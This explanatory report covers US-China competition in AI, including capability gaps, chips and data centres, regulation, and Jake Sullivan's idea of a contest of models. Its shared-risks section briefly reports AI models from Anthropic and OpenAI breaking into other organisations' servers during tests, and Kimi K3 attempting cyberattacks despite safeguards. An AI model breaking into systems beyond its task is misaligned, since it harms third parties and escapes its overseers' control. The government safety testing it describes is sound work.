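# Competition between the United States and China over AI and technology models, and whether it makes cooperation on safety harder

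## What are the United States and China competing over in AI, and where does each stand?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of national power. Many American officials also see a contest over which country's political and economic system, or "model", delivers better results. Yet both countries face dangers from AI that neither can keep out alone, so they have a reason to cooperate on safety while they compete on most other things. How hard it is to cooperate depends partly on what they are competing over and how large the gap between them is.

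An AI model is a trained program, such as the one behind a chatbot. Developers make it by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, until its outputs become useful. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Training a model, and then running it for millions of users, takes compute, or processing power, mostly from specialised chips. Training the version of ChatGPT that came out in 2023 took about 25,000 graphics chips, and by 2030 the number could reach millions, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Because AI depends on this hardware, the United States uses export controls, which are government limits on selling or giving access to listed goods and technologies abroad, to keep the best AI chips out of China.

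American companies mostly keep the parameters of their best AI models secret and sell access over the internet, while Chinese companies often publish theirs. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, and their developers cannot recall them.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance (Doubao) |
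| Main designer of AI chips | Nvidia | Huawei (Ascend chips) |
| Main government bodies | The White House; Congress; the Commerce Department, which runs export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office | The National Development and Reform Commission (economic planning); the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the Cyberspace Administration |

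### The best AI models

Every AI model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single capability score. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored about 147 on this index. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of China's strongest models, came out that September and scored 145.

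Those data stop in December 2025, and estimates for 2026 vary. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight AI models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January. Most of the strongest open-weight AI models are Chinese, so this gap roughly indicates China's own lag. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, gave a range of three to 12 months in a report that appeared in Chinese translation as 虎嗅网's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag may reach nine months as chip controls and a crackdown on copying from American AI models take hold.

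Other sources describe a near tie. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports a gap of 2.7 percent between the two countries' top AI models. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures conflict with the estimates in months less than they seem to. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to eight points on an index where the leaders stood at around 150 at the end of 2025, or roughly 5 percent, so a gap of a few percent on a test score can amount to several months of work. The lag in months is the better guide, because an index of this kind has no natural zero and percentage differences on it mean little.

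An average can also hide large differences between skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for general ability in July 2026, shortly after its release, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers measured its hacking skills that same month. On a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American AI models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best AI models achieved in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The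 results cover only cyber skills, and the testers call them preliminary.

All these comparisons cover only AI models that companies have released or are about to release, not those that laboratories keep for their own use. They also don't show how the followers keep up. In a November 2026 report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American AI models. If that is right, China's position depends partly on continued access to American products, and the lag could widen if China lost that access.

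### Chips and data centres

The American lead is much larger in compute. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could drop to around 1 percent by 2028.

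*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Huawei does not publish what Horinger holds, so Cottier and Bye started by identifying the cooling units on its buildings in satellite images. The heat a building can shed limits the electricity its computers can use. Four buildings had dense enough cooling for AI chips, with room for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them appeared to be running.

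Next they used Huawei's sales over time, assuming four months between sale and installation, to estimate that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. One 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison, so Horinger comes to about 81,000 "H100-equivalents", or 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry for the site, projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

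A single data centre does not show a country's total compute. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it, and China could spread its chips over many mid-sized sites. National totals avoid that problem but depend on uncertain estimates of smuggling. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, but the smuggled amount could be less than half or more than double that. Counting only the chips located in China also omits those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

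China's position looks better in electricity than in AI compute. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a study from the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, put American data centre capacity at 56 gigawatts for the end of 2026 and China's at over 24. That is an American lead of a little over two to one, compared with about seven to one in AI compute, though the capacity figures include ordinary data centres as well as those for AI. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that China's vast construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap. That is possible, but China is currently short of chips, and more power cannot make up for that shortage.

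This is why there is interest in whether Chinese AI models can run without Nvidia's chips. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), show that half of all answers begin within 277 milliseconds and then run at about 138 tokens (word fragments) a second. DeepSeek says the system already serves real users on a large scale.

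The company reported these numbers itself, and they cover running a finished AI model, which is less demanding than training a new one. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) explain that the two companies need each other because Huawei has no frontier laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs. They expect DeepSeek to depend mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027. For now, the release is good evidence that China can serve users on its own chips, but much weaker evidence that it can train frontier models on them.

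### Use in the economy, the armed forces and other countries

A country can trail at the frontier and still gain more from AI if its factories and offices start using cheaper models sooner. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, argues that the United States and China are running different races. Cut off from the best chips, Chinese companies concentrated on dozens of open models that DW (2026) describes as "good enough", while American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the frontier.

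It is hard to say whether China is ahead in everyday use of AI. Xin Guobin, a vice minister of industry, told a press conference in August that AI now reaches across the whole industrial chain, from research and design to maintenance, according to the state news agency Xinhua (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). That could mean daily use in most factories or a pilot project at each stage. Consumer numbers are firmer. Everlyn and colleagues count 345 million monthly users for Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot.

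Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But revenue understates how much Chinese models are used, because open-weight models can spread without earning their developers anything, and the CNAS report found Chinese prices as much as 17 times lower than those of comparable American models. The House Homeland Security Committee found Chinese open-weight models in use across the American economy and said much of this use is hard to track. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thinks the American strategy of building the most advanced models could be losing ground to these cheaper alternatives.

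There is little public evidence about military use of AI, since armed forces on both sides keep most of it secret. CNAS judged leading Chinese models already good enough to support intelligence analysis and the planning of operations, although energy use and slow responses had kept armed forces from deploying them widely. It based that judgment on a coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which those models solved about 50 to 56 percent of the tasks, five to ten points behind American ones. A coding score is weak evidence of how a model performs in a command post, and the models in that comparison, such as Kimi K2.5, are already a generation old.

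The two countries also compete for users abroad, where low prices and open weights help China. *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (凤凰网, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MIT and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which found that China's open AI models took 17.1 percent of worldwide downloads and American ones took 15.8 percent.

### Dangers that both countries share

AI safety here means preventing serious harm from AI. The harm could come about in four ways, and each could reach both countries:

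- Misuse, when people use AI to attack computer systems or build weapons. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American AI models did, and noted that anyone who runs an open-weight AI model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.
- Accident, when a system does damage that nobody intended. Anthropic went through more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude AI models had broken into other organisations' systems, as 凤凰网 recounts.
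- Military escalation, when AI in weapons or warning systems misreads a situation, or speeds up decisions so much that a crisis turns into a war.
- Loss of human control, when an AI system pursues aims of its own and people cannot stop it. Chinese media described an incident at OpenAI in these terms in 2026, after the company disclosed that its AI models had broken into Hugging Face's servers during a test.

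These categories overlap, and the OpenAI case would also fit under accident. Borders offer little protection against these risks, which is what matters for diplomacy. A criminal in a third country can use an open-weight AI model from Hangzhou against a hospital in Ohio or Wuhan. Experts from both countries already discuss many of these risks. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentions talks on loss of control, AI-enabled cyber threats and biological risks, and reports similar worries on both sides regardless of politics.

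Some forms of cooperation require much more of a rival than others. Talks require the least. They include official meetings and Track 2 dialogues, in which scholars, companies or former officials meet without speaking for their governments. Tsinghua CISS (2026) counts 14 rounds of one such dialogue, with the Brookings Institution in Washington, since October 2019. Shared warnings require more. One government tells the other about an incident or a newly discovered danger, which may mean admitting a failure. In September 2026 the two countries' leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

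Common rules would commit both sides to the same conduct, such as testing AI models for certain dangers before release. Verified limits are the most demanding form of cooperation. Each side would agree to limit what it builds or deploys and let the other check its compliance, which means giving a rival some view into its data centres or laboratories.

### Rules at home, and Chinese warnings about losing control

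China regulates AI more tightly than the United States does, though it has no general AI law yet. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to assess their security and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. Much of this regulation is meant to control content. The authorities have also developed nearly 200 key technical standards, by the Ministry of Industry's count, and are organising AI ethics reviews in several cities.

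A broader law has been slow to arrive. The planning commission promised in July 2026 to speed it up, as IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported, and repeated the promise on 3 November. Under the November plan, according to 凤凰网, safety standards are to cover the whole life of an AI system, and developers and operators are to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. Companies will also get transition periods and "sandboxes" where they can try out products under lighter rules. Much of the plan is reassuring for industry, and nobody can know how strictly the law will treat frontier AI until a text appears.

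The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI safety. The historian Niall Ferguson of the Hoover Institution complains that the federal government has resisted the states' attempts to regulate AI and left the job to Congress. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. CAISI tests AI models and publishes its findings, but has no authority to license them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes the whole race between the two superpowers as unregulated in any meaningful sense. That is too strong for China, which has binding rules, but it is more accurate on the narrower question of who may build the most dangerous systems and under what conditions.

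Chinese officials have become more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements, including some from Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025 and Xi Jinping's address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2026. One passage calls on all countries to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superhuman AI, chose statements it finds encouraging, and many of them come from speeches to foreign audiences, where such language commits China to little.

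China's domestic statements on AI risk are harder to discount. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In November "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier AI already shows signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026), called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Qiushi's main readers are Party officials, so diplomacy alone does not explain the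 essay well. The essay does not bind any ministry, but it makes it easier for Chinese officials to raise loss of control as a serious matter, at home and with Americans.

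## What did Jake Sullivan mean by a competition of models?

Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025. Before that, he directed policy planning at the State Department under Hillary Clinton and advised Biden when Biden was vice president. He now teaches at Harvard, where one of his courses deals with geopolitics in the age of AI, according to PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*.

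A "competition of models" is a rivalry between states to show, at home and abroad, that their own system works better. The exact phrase does not seem to be Sullivan's. The nearest wording in his main writings on China is "an emerging contest of models", from Campbell and Sullivan's *Competition Without Catastrophe* (2019), an essay in the journal Foreign Affairs. He has not set the idea out as a complete theory, but it runs through seven years of his essays, speeches and interviews, and he stresses different parts of it at different times.

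### A stronger ideological challenge than the Soviet Union

Sullivan wrote the 2019 essay with Kurt Campbell, a former assistant secretary of state for East Asia who later served with him under Biden. By then Washington had largely given up on "engagement", the hope that trade and diplomacy would gradually change China. Officials spoke of "strategic competition" instead, but Campbell and Sullivan complained that nobody had explained what the competition was over or what winning it would mean.

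They thought China might prove a stronger ideological challenge than the Soviet Union, even though it was making much less effort to convert other countries. Powerful states tend to shape the international order in their own likeness, so the rise of an autocratic superpower could pull other countries towards autocracy even if it didn't try to. China's mixture of authoritarian capitalism and digital surveillance might also last longer than Marxism and attract more governments. And Chinese support for autocrats would help leaders who were already dismantling their own democracies.

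China's economy makes this more plausible. No American adversary in the twentieth century, including the Soviet Union, reached 60 percent of American GDP. China passed that mark in 2014, and by 2019 it was the top trading partner of more than two-thirds of the world's countries. A government looking for an example to follow has a much richer one in China than it ever had in the Soviet Union.

The essay has less evidence that the pull was already working. It says that Ecuador and Ethiopia might look to China for investment or surveillance technology, but hardly saw this as turning away from the United States. A country can buy Chinese technology without admiring China's political system. Campbell and Sullivan recognized this, and wrote that the dividing lines were fuzzier than in the Cold War.

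A year later, in *China Has Two Paths To Global Domination* (2020), Sullivan and Hal Brands, a professor of global affairs at Johns Hopkins University, gave a fuller account of how China might gain world leadership. It could first dominate the western Pacific and drive American forces away from its shores. Or it could leave the military balance there roughly as it was and concentrate on the world's economic rules, technology standards and political institutions. In the second case, the United States could keep a strong military position in Asia and still lose world leadership to China.

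Sullivan and Brands based the second road on America's rise. After 1945 the United States turned economic strength into political influence, stayed ahead in innovation and set the main international rules. China could try to do the same. Sullivan and Brands warned that the intentions of secretive regimes are hard to read, and they disagreed with each other about whether stable relations were still possible.

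The essay came out in May 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, which publicly tested both systems. In their view, neither did well. China covered up the first outbreak and then used the crisis to promote its model abroad, while the American government failed to organise a national response or even give out accurate information. Sullivan still held this view of the American response when he took office.

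### The argument in four steps

Sullivan spoke on 29 January 2021, nine days after Biden's inauguration and about three weeks after rioters stormed the Capitol, at an event recorded in the United States Institute of Peace's *Passing the Baton 2021* (2021). Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, asked him how to balance interests and values in dealing with China. He answered that China was arguing that "the Chinese model is better than the American model" and pointing to American dysfunction and division as proof. He added that Chinese leaders "right from the top" now drew this contrast openly, though he quoted none of them.

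This is his clearest statement of the idea. Together with his other speeches from that year, it gives an argument in four steps:

1. People judge political systems by their results. Biden told Congress in April 2021 that the question of the time was whether democracy or autocracy could better deliver for its citizens and meet the major challenges of the age. Good principles are not enough on this view. A democracy has to prove that it works.
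2. Technology is where results now show. Sullivan told Rice that the whole contest "comes home to roost with technology", and he named AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and clean energy.
3. Other countries, and a country's own citizens, draw conclusions from what they see. Sullivan spoke of "the shine coming off the American model" because of racial and economic inequality and the state of American democracy itself.
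4. Renewal at home is therefore foreign policy. He called getting America's own house in order the most profound national security challenge it faced.

Sullivan gave the *2021 Lowy Lecture* (2021) by video to an Australian audience in November. The first achievement he described was a $1.2 trillion law to pay for roads, ports and other infrastructure. He admitted that this was an odd subject for a national security adviser, but said that America's greatest power to shape events abroad comes from the strength of its own economy and society. *The Sources of American Power* (2023) makes a similar case, describing a new foundation of American strength as the essence of Biden's foreign policy.

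In the second step, a result in technology can mean either who leads or what the technology does to people's freedom. Sullivan discussed both in a July 2021 speech to an AI conference, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission*, which divided the digital revolution into three waves.

During the first wave, in the early years of the internet, people in the West assumed that new technology would naturally favour democracy. The second wave was an authoritarian counter-attack. China built a censorship system and cut its internet off from much of the world, then combined hundreds of millions of cameras with facial recognition. Over the same period the United States lost ground in hardware. Its share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity was more than 35 percent in 1990 and later shrank by two-thirds. The third wave was only a hope that democracies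 would build trustworthy technology that strengthened democratic institutions.

According to Sullivan, technology does not favour either system by itself, and a country could lead in it and still fail the test. He conceded that democracies were also struggling with disinformation and surveillance that came from technologies they had expected to help them.

The third step is the weakest of the four. In the summer of 2025, the host of the technology podcast The Cognitive Revolution asked Sullivan how countries outside the rivalry saw it. Sullivan replied that most are "pretty unsentimental" and look at who has the better technology (*Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*). His answer supports the view that results matter, but gives much less support to the idea that governments which buy a country's technology go on to admire or copy its politics.

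It is also hard to judge which system is doing better. At a meeting in early 2024, published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, audience member Dan Rosen asked whether a competition between systems doesn't require a view on how well the other side's economy is doing. Sullivan declined to give one, saying that experts disagreed widely and that any working assumption had to be humble and open to change. That is a sensible position for an official speaking in public, but if even the White House can't say confidently how well the Chinese system is performing, foreign governments will struggle to compare the two.

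### Competing by example, over rules and to spread a system

People who discuss a competition of models often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. Sullivan has made all three at various times.

Competing by example means making your own system work so well that others respect it. Both countries can succeed, because better hospitals in China do not make American ones worse. In 2021, Sullivan usually meant this kind of competition. In the Lowy Lecture, he described a vaccine programme run by the United States, Japan, Australia and India as a way to prove that democracies can deliver. He and Campbell had advised Washington to promote democratic values for their own sake, not to score points against China.

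Sullivan applied the same thinking to Africa at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said American officials should ask what they could offer an African country that would meet its needs, rather than how to gain an advantage over China there. He graded his own administration "incomplete" on this because China was bringing large amounts of money and the United States had too little to offer in comparison.

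Countries competing to write rules want to set trade terms, technical standards and norms of conduct. In this kind of competition, one side's success is more likely to come at the other's expense, because a standards body that adopts one design usually passes over another. But a government may want its companies' patents in a telecoms standard without caring how other countries choose their leaders. Sullivan told the Lowy audience that the United States would "unapologetically" seek rules that advanced its interests and, as far as possible, reflected its values.

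Competing to spread a system means trying to get other countries to adopt it, as both sides did in the Cold War. The claim that a country is doing this needs the most evidence, because it is about both what the government intends and whether other countries really change. In 2019 Campbell and Sullivan wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was seeking converts as the two sides had in the Cold War, but that China might be a serious challenge even if it did not explicitly try to export its system.

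Sullivan used stronger language in *The Tech High Ground* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, where he wrote that Beijing was in effect exporting "an operating system for authoritarianism". He meant the packages of telecoms equipment, cloud computing, surveillance systems and payment platforms that China sells to developing countries with cheap financing. He argued that these products favour state control and censorship by default. He inferred this from how the products work, so his argument does not depend on China having a plan to change anyone's government. It also does not establish what buyers do with the products.

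Sullivan wants American technology to do something similar for democratic values, so that they are "baked into the code" of the digital economy. By his description, the United States would also spread parts of its system through its products. The Chinese government rejects the wider framing. Kulacki (2024) reports in *China Rejects US Theory of Great Power Competition* that foreign minister Wang Yi repeatedly told Sullivan that Beijing does not see a struggle for global supremacy.

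One of Sullivan's concerns doesn't fit any of these claims very well. In 2019 the general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team publicly supported protesters in Hong Kong. The Chinese government reacted furiously, and the American league, in Sullivan's account, had to give in. He told The Cognitive Revolution that if the whole world ran on Chinese AI, China could punish speech everywhere. China could do this without persuading anyone that its system was better, because other people would depend on it. Dependence became a much larger part of his argument in 2026.

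### Managed competition

A contest over whose system is better could easily become a campaign to bring the other system down. Sullivan's policy for preventing that is managed competition, in which the two countries compete hard but use diplomacy and agreed limits to keep their rivalry from turning into conflict. The idea goes back to the 2019 essay, in which he and Campbell described competition as "a condition to be managed rather than a problem to be solved". By 2025 he put it more bluntly, saying the aim was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition intensively.

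The policy rules out trying to change China's government. America's Cold War strategy of containment rested on a prediction that the Soviet Union would eventually collapse on its own. Campbell and Sullivan saw no basis for a similar prediction about China, whose Communist Party had shown a remarkable and often brutal ability to adapt. If the Chinese state did collapse, they expected the causes to be internal. Sullivan said in early 2024 that decades of American efforts to shape or change China had not succeeded.

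Nathan Labenz, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, described to Sullivan a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that democracies should use a lead in AI to persuade China to give up competing with them. Labenz thought this sounded like regime change. Sullivan replied that he respected Amodei, but that regime change should not be an aim of American policy. He said the United States has to deal with China's government "as it is". He wants America to outperform the Chinese system, which he expects to last for the foreseeable future.

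He is equally doubtful about a grand bargain, meaning a single settlement that would end the rivalry. In the version he and Campbell criticised in 2019, the United States would concede a sphere of influence in Asia to China. They objected that this would sacrifice allies in return for unenforceable promises, and that China would probably break the deal once it grew stronger. In 2025 Sullivan made a more general objection, saying that both countries will keep competing whatever they sign because competition is a "chronic condition" of their relationship.

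Sullivan's best example of managed competition is 2023, which he described in detail at the Council on Foreign Relations. Early that year, a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, and high-level contact stopped. China had already frozen military talks and cooperation on drugs and climate. In May, Sullivan spent two days with Wang Yi in Vienna, and over the summer several senior American officials went to Beijing. He met Wang again in Malta in September. Biden and Xi Jinping then met in California in November, where they restarted military communication and cooperation against fentanyl, and announced talks on the risks of AI.

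During the same months, the United States tightened its controls on chips and restricted American investment in Chinese technology. Sullivan's officials used the meetings to explain these measures and did not withdraw them to get a summit. This is reasonable evidence that hard competition and useful diplomacy can happen at the same time. But it covers only one year, which started with China cutting off the channels that managed competition depends on. Sullivan said it was an open question whether military communication would survive the next crisis.

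Sullivan has two reasons for thinking that competition and cooperation are compatible. First, both countries need to deal with dangers such as pandemics and climate change, so neither is doing the other a favour by helping. Second, he and Campbell argued that if Washington looks too eager to cooperate, Beijing will demand concessions. They advised leading with competition, offering cooperation afterwards and refusing to trade one for the other. In 2026 Sullivan added that a technologically stronger America would have more leverage to secure agreements on risk. The bargaining argument depends on Chinese officials seeing American pressure as resolve and responding by negotiating, but they could also see it as hostility and stop talking.

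Sullivan mostly left the clash of values out of the talks on AI. He told the Council's audience that the United States and China have very different visions of how to govern AI, and that their dialogue would therefore focus on the responsibility both have to manage its risks.

Managed competition is least clear about what happens if one side pulls far ahead. The policy is based on the assumption that neither country will win outright. Yet in the same 2025 interview Sullivan said he would like the United States to win the race to the most powerful kinds of AI. Labenz asked whether the two countries would have to stop pursuing strategic dominance, since otherwise each would have reason to fear the other's progress. Sullivan admitted that his answer would sound "a little bit evasive". He said it was too early for explicit declarations and that some uncertainty was manageable for now. He may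 be right about the timing, but without a declaration China has to guess what the United States would do with a decisive lead.

### From ideology to production

For several years Sullivan was associated with a policy of keeping the United States several generations ahead in chips and AI, which The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) calls "the Sullivan doctrine". He still wants that lead and defends the "small yard, high fence" approach of tightly guarding a few technologies. But in *The Tech High Ground* he argues that a lead at the frontier is no longer enough.

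Sullivan writes that China was following a different strategy from the United States, though American policymakers assumed for decades that it was following the same one a few steps behind. The United States concentrated on breakthroughs and trusted that wealth, military strength and influence would follow. China worked on what comes after a breakthrough, and put production, scale and control of critical inputs at the centre of its strategy. It doesn't have to lead in every field if it controls things that other advanced economies and armed forces cannot do without.

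Sullivan's main example is batteries. China first captured the supply chain, then used that position to take the lead in battery innovation as well, and it now makes more than 70 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Sullivan argues that engineering knowledge leaves with the factories, and that a country that stops making things gradually gets worse at inventing them. Americans had long believed the opposite, that they could keep research and design at home while manufacturing went abroad. Control of inputs also gives China leverage, which it has already used by cutting off supplies of processed rare earths and magnets during trade disputes.

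In 2021 Sullivan worried that the American system looked divided and unjust. In 2026 he gives the competition of models a more practical meaning by comparing what each system is good at. China's government can direct state banks, regulation and public purchasing towards one goal, and can tolerate enormous waste because no voters will punish it. America's universities, markets and legal protections produce more breakthroughs, but builders can wait a decade for a permit, and investors prefer software to factories. He doesn't want the United States to copy China. As evidence that it can act quickly in its own way, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the programme that developed and delivered Covid vaccines under President Trump.

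The change is real, but mostly one of emphasis. The 2019 essay had already said that China saw economic power as the main arena of competition, and in July 2021 Sullivan lamented the loss of chip factories. The clearest break came after the summer of 2025, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that if America stayed at the cutting edge of AI, its soft power would "take care of itself". Less than a year later he was warning that inventing something first means little if others put it to use faster. He also rejected the image of a race with a finish line, because the contest has no end date.

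The idea of different races fits batteries better than it fits AI. The United States and its allies control advanced chips, the critical input for AI, which is why Sullivan wants to keep the export controls. His argument applies to everyday use of AI, where low prices can matter more than having the most advanced models, but the figures in his essay are about batteries.

Sullivan now has two standards for success, and they are in tension. The first is whether the competition benefits Americans. He writes that the United States will have failed if it pulls ahead of China on some measure but its people are no safer and have no better opportunities. China could do well by the same standard without taking anything from America. The second is whether American technology becomes "the prevailing model" for the world's digital economy, and by that standard every country that chooses a Chinese system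 is a loss. His four main goals are a stronger industrial base, military innovation, a democratic digital order, and stability and cooperation with China. He says there is no formula for finding the right balance.

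## Is it really a contest between democracy and autocracy?

Sullivan compares the American and Chinese systems on many points, including battery factories and building permits. President Biden described the competition more simply, as a contest between democracy and autocracy. His version implies that the two governments are promoting rival political systems, that AI strengthens one kind of government against the other, and that a lead in AI shows which kind works better. There is good evidence that AI helps autocrats stay in power, but the rest of what his version implies is much harder to defend.

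### The case for taking the contest literally

Hal Brands, who wrote with Sullivan in 2020, defended Biden's framing in *The Emerging Biden Doctrine* (2021). He thought Biden had correctly identified the main challenge of the age, although Biden had mocked the idea of China as a serious competitor as recently as 2019.

Brands argued that the way governments behave at home shapes what they want abroad. A government that depends on censorship will be uncomfortable in an international order with liberal principles, so it will try to weaken or replace that order. He feared that Russia and China would protect autocracy in ways that endangered democracy. China was already using its huge market to punish critics in Europe and Australia, supplying other autocrats with tools of repression, and rewriting the rules of international organisations to protect governments like its own. He worried most about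 its spending on AI and 5G telecoms, because he believed China intended to use it to spread autocratic influence and overtake the democracies.

None of this requires China to convert other countries to autocracy. Brands also counted democracy's decay from within as a threat, citing the violent attempt to overturn the 2020 US election. Like Sullivan, he thought democracies also compete with China by governing well.

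He acknowledged that the contest does not divide neatly between democracies and autocracies. To contain China, the United States needs help from governments that are barely or not at all democratic, such as Vietnam's. Democratic allies also have their own interests, and European exporters were counting on Chinese customers for their recovery from the pandemic. Biden even dropped his opposition to Nord Stream 2, a Russian gas pipeline, hoping to win Germany's support against China, which gave Moscow more leverage over the democracies of eastern Europe. A country's form of government therefore does not reliably predict which side it will take.

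In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, applies the argument to AI. He points out that Chinese regulations require AI models to "uphold core socialist values". He shares Sullivan's worry about the surveillance systems that China sells to developing countries, and fears that cheap authoritarian AI could spread across the world by outselling slightly better American products.

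Values can spread this way. A chatbot that avoids subjects the Communist Party dislikes will avoid them in Nairobi too, unless somebody retrains it. But Drexel's account of the internet's history suggests that the transfer isn't automatic. American engineers designed the internet to be open and hard to control, yet it did not make China liberal, and American companies gave China a great deal of help in building its system of censorship and surveillance. Chinese technology likewise need not make its buyers authoritarian, and much depends on what they want to do with it. Drexel also thinks that some American AI products, such as deepfakes and targeted political manipulation, may already be doing democracy more harm than good.

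### Does China want converts?

Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Pepinsky, then government professors at Cornell University, argued against Biden's framing in *The Clash of Systems?*, a 2021 essay in Foreign Affairs. They expanded on their reasoning in an interview with The China Project, a news site.

Pepinsky defines an ideology as an idea of how states should govern themselves, tied to an idea of how the world should be ordered. The United States and the Soviet Union both promoted such ideas during the Cold War. Many Americans, including Pepinsky, still believe in democracy in this way, but he thinks they are wrong to assume that China must believe in autocracy in the same way.

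Pepinsky tested the assumption on Southeast Asia, his own field. If China were trying to spread its system, it should get on best with the governments that most resemble it. Vietnam comes closest, with a ruling communist party and similar institutions, yet the two countries fought a war in 1979 and still compete for influence in the South China Sea. China found it easier to work with the Philippines under Rodrigo Duterte, an elected president who was not a Marxist-Leninist. Its friendship with authoritarian Cambodia owes more to both countries' old rivalries with Vietnam than to shared beliefs. Pepinsky thinks Singapore is the only country in the region with a plausible political affinity to China, and its case would not carry over to Malaysia or Indonesia.

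This is good evidence that China does not choose its friends by ideology. But it comes from a single region, and it doesn't show how Chinese equipment affects a country after a friendly government buys it.

Weiss thinks the Chinese Communist Party mainly wants to keep its rule safe. If liberal democracy is the natural end point of political development, then one-party rule in China is temporary. The Party therefore has an interest in discrediting that idea, and it does so by claiming that China is democratic in its own way. For this purpose it needs other governments to accept its system as legitimate, but not to adopt it.

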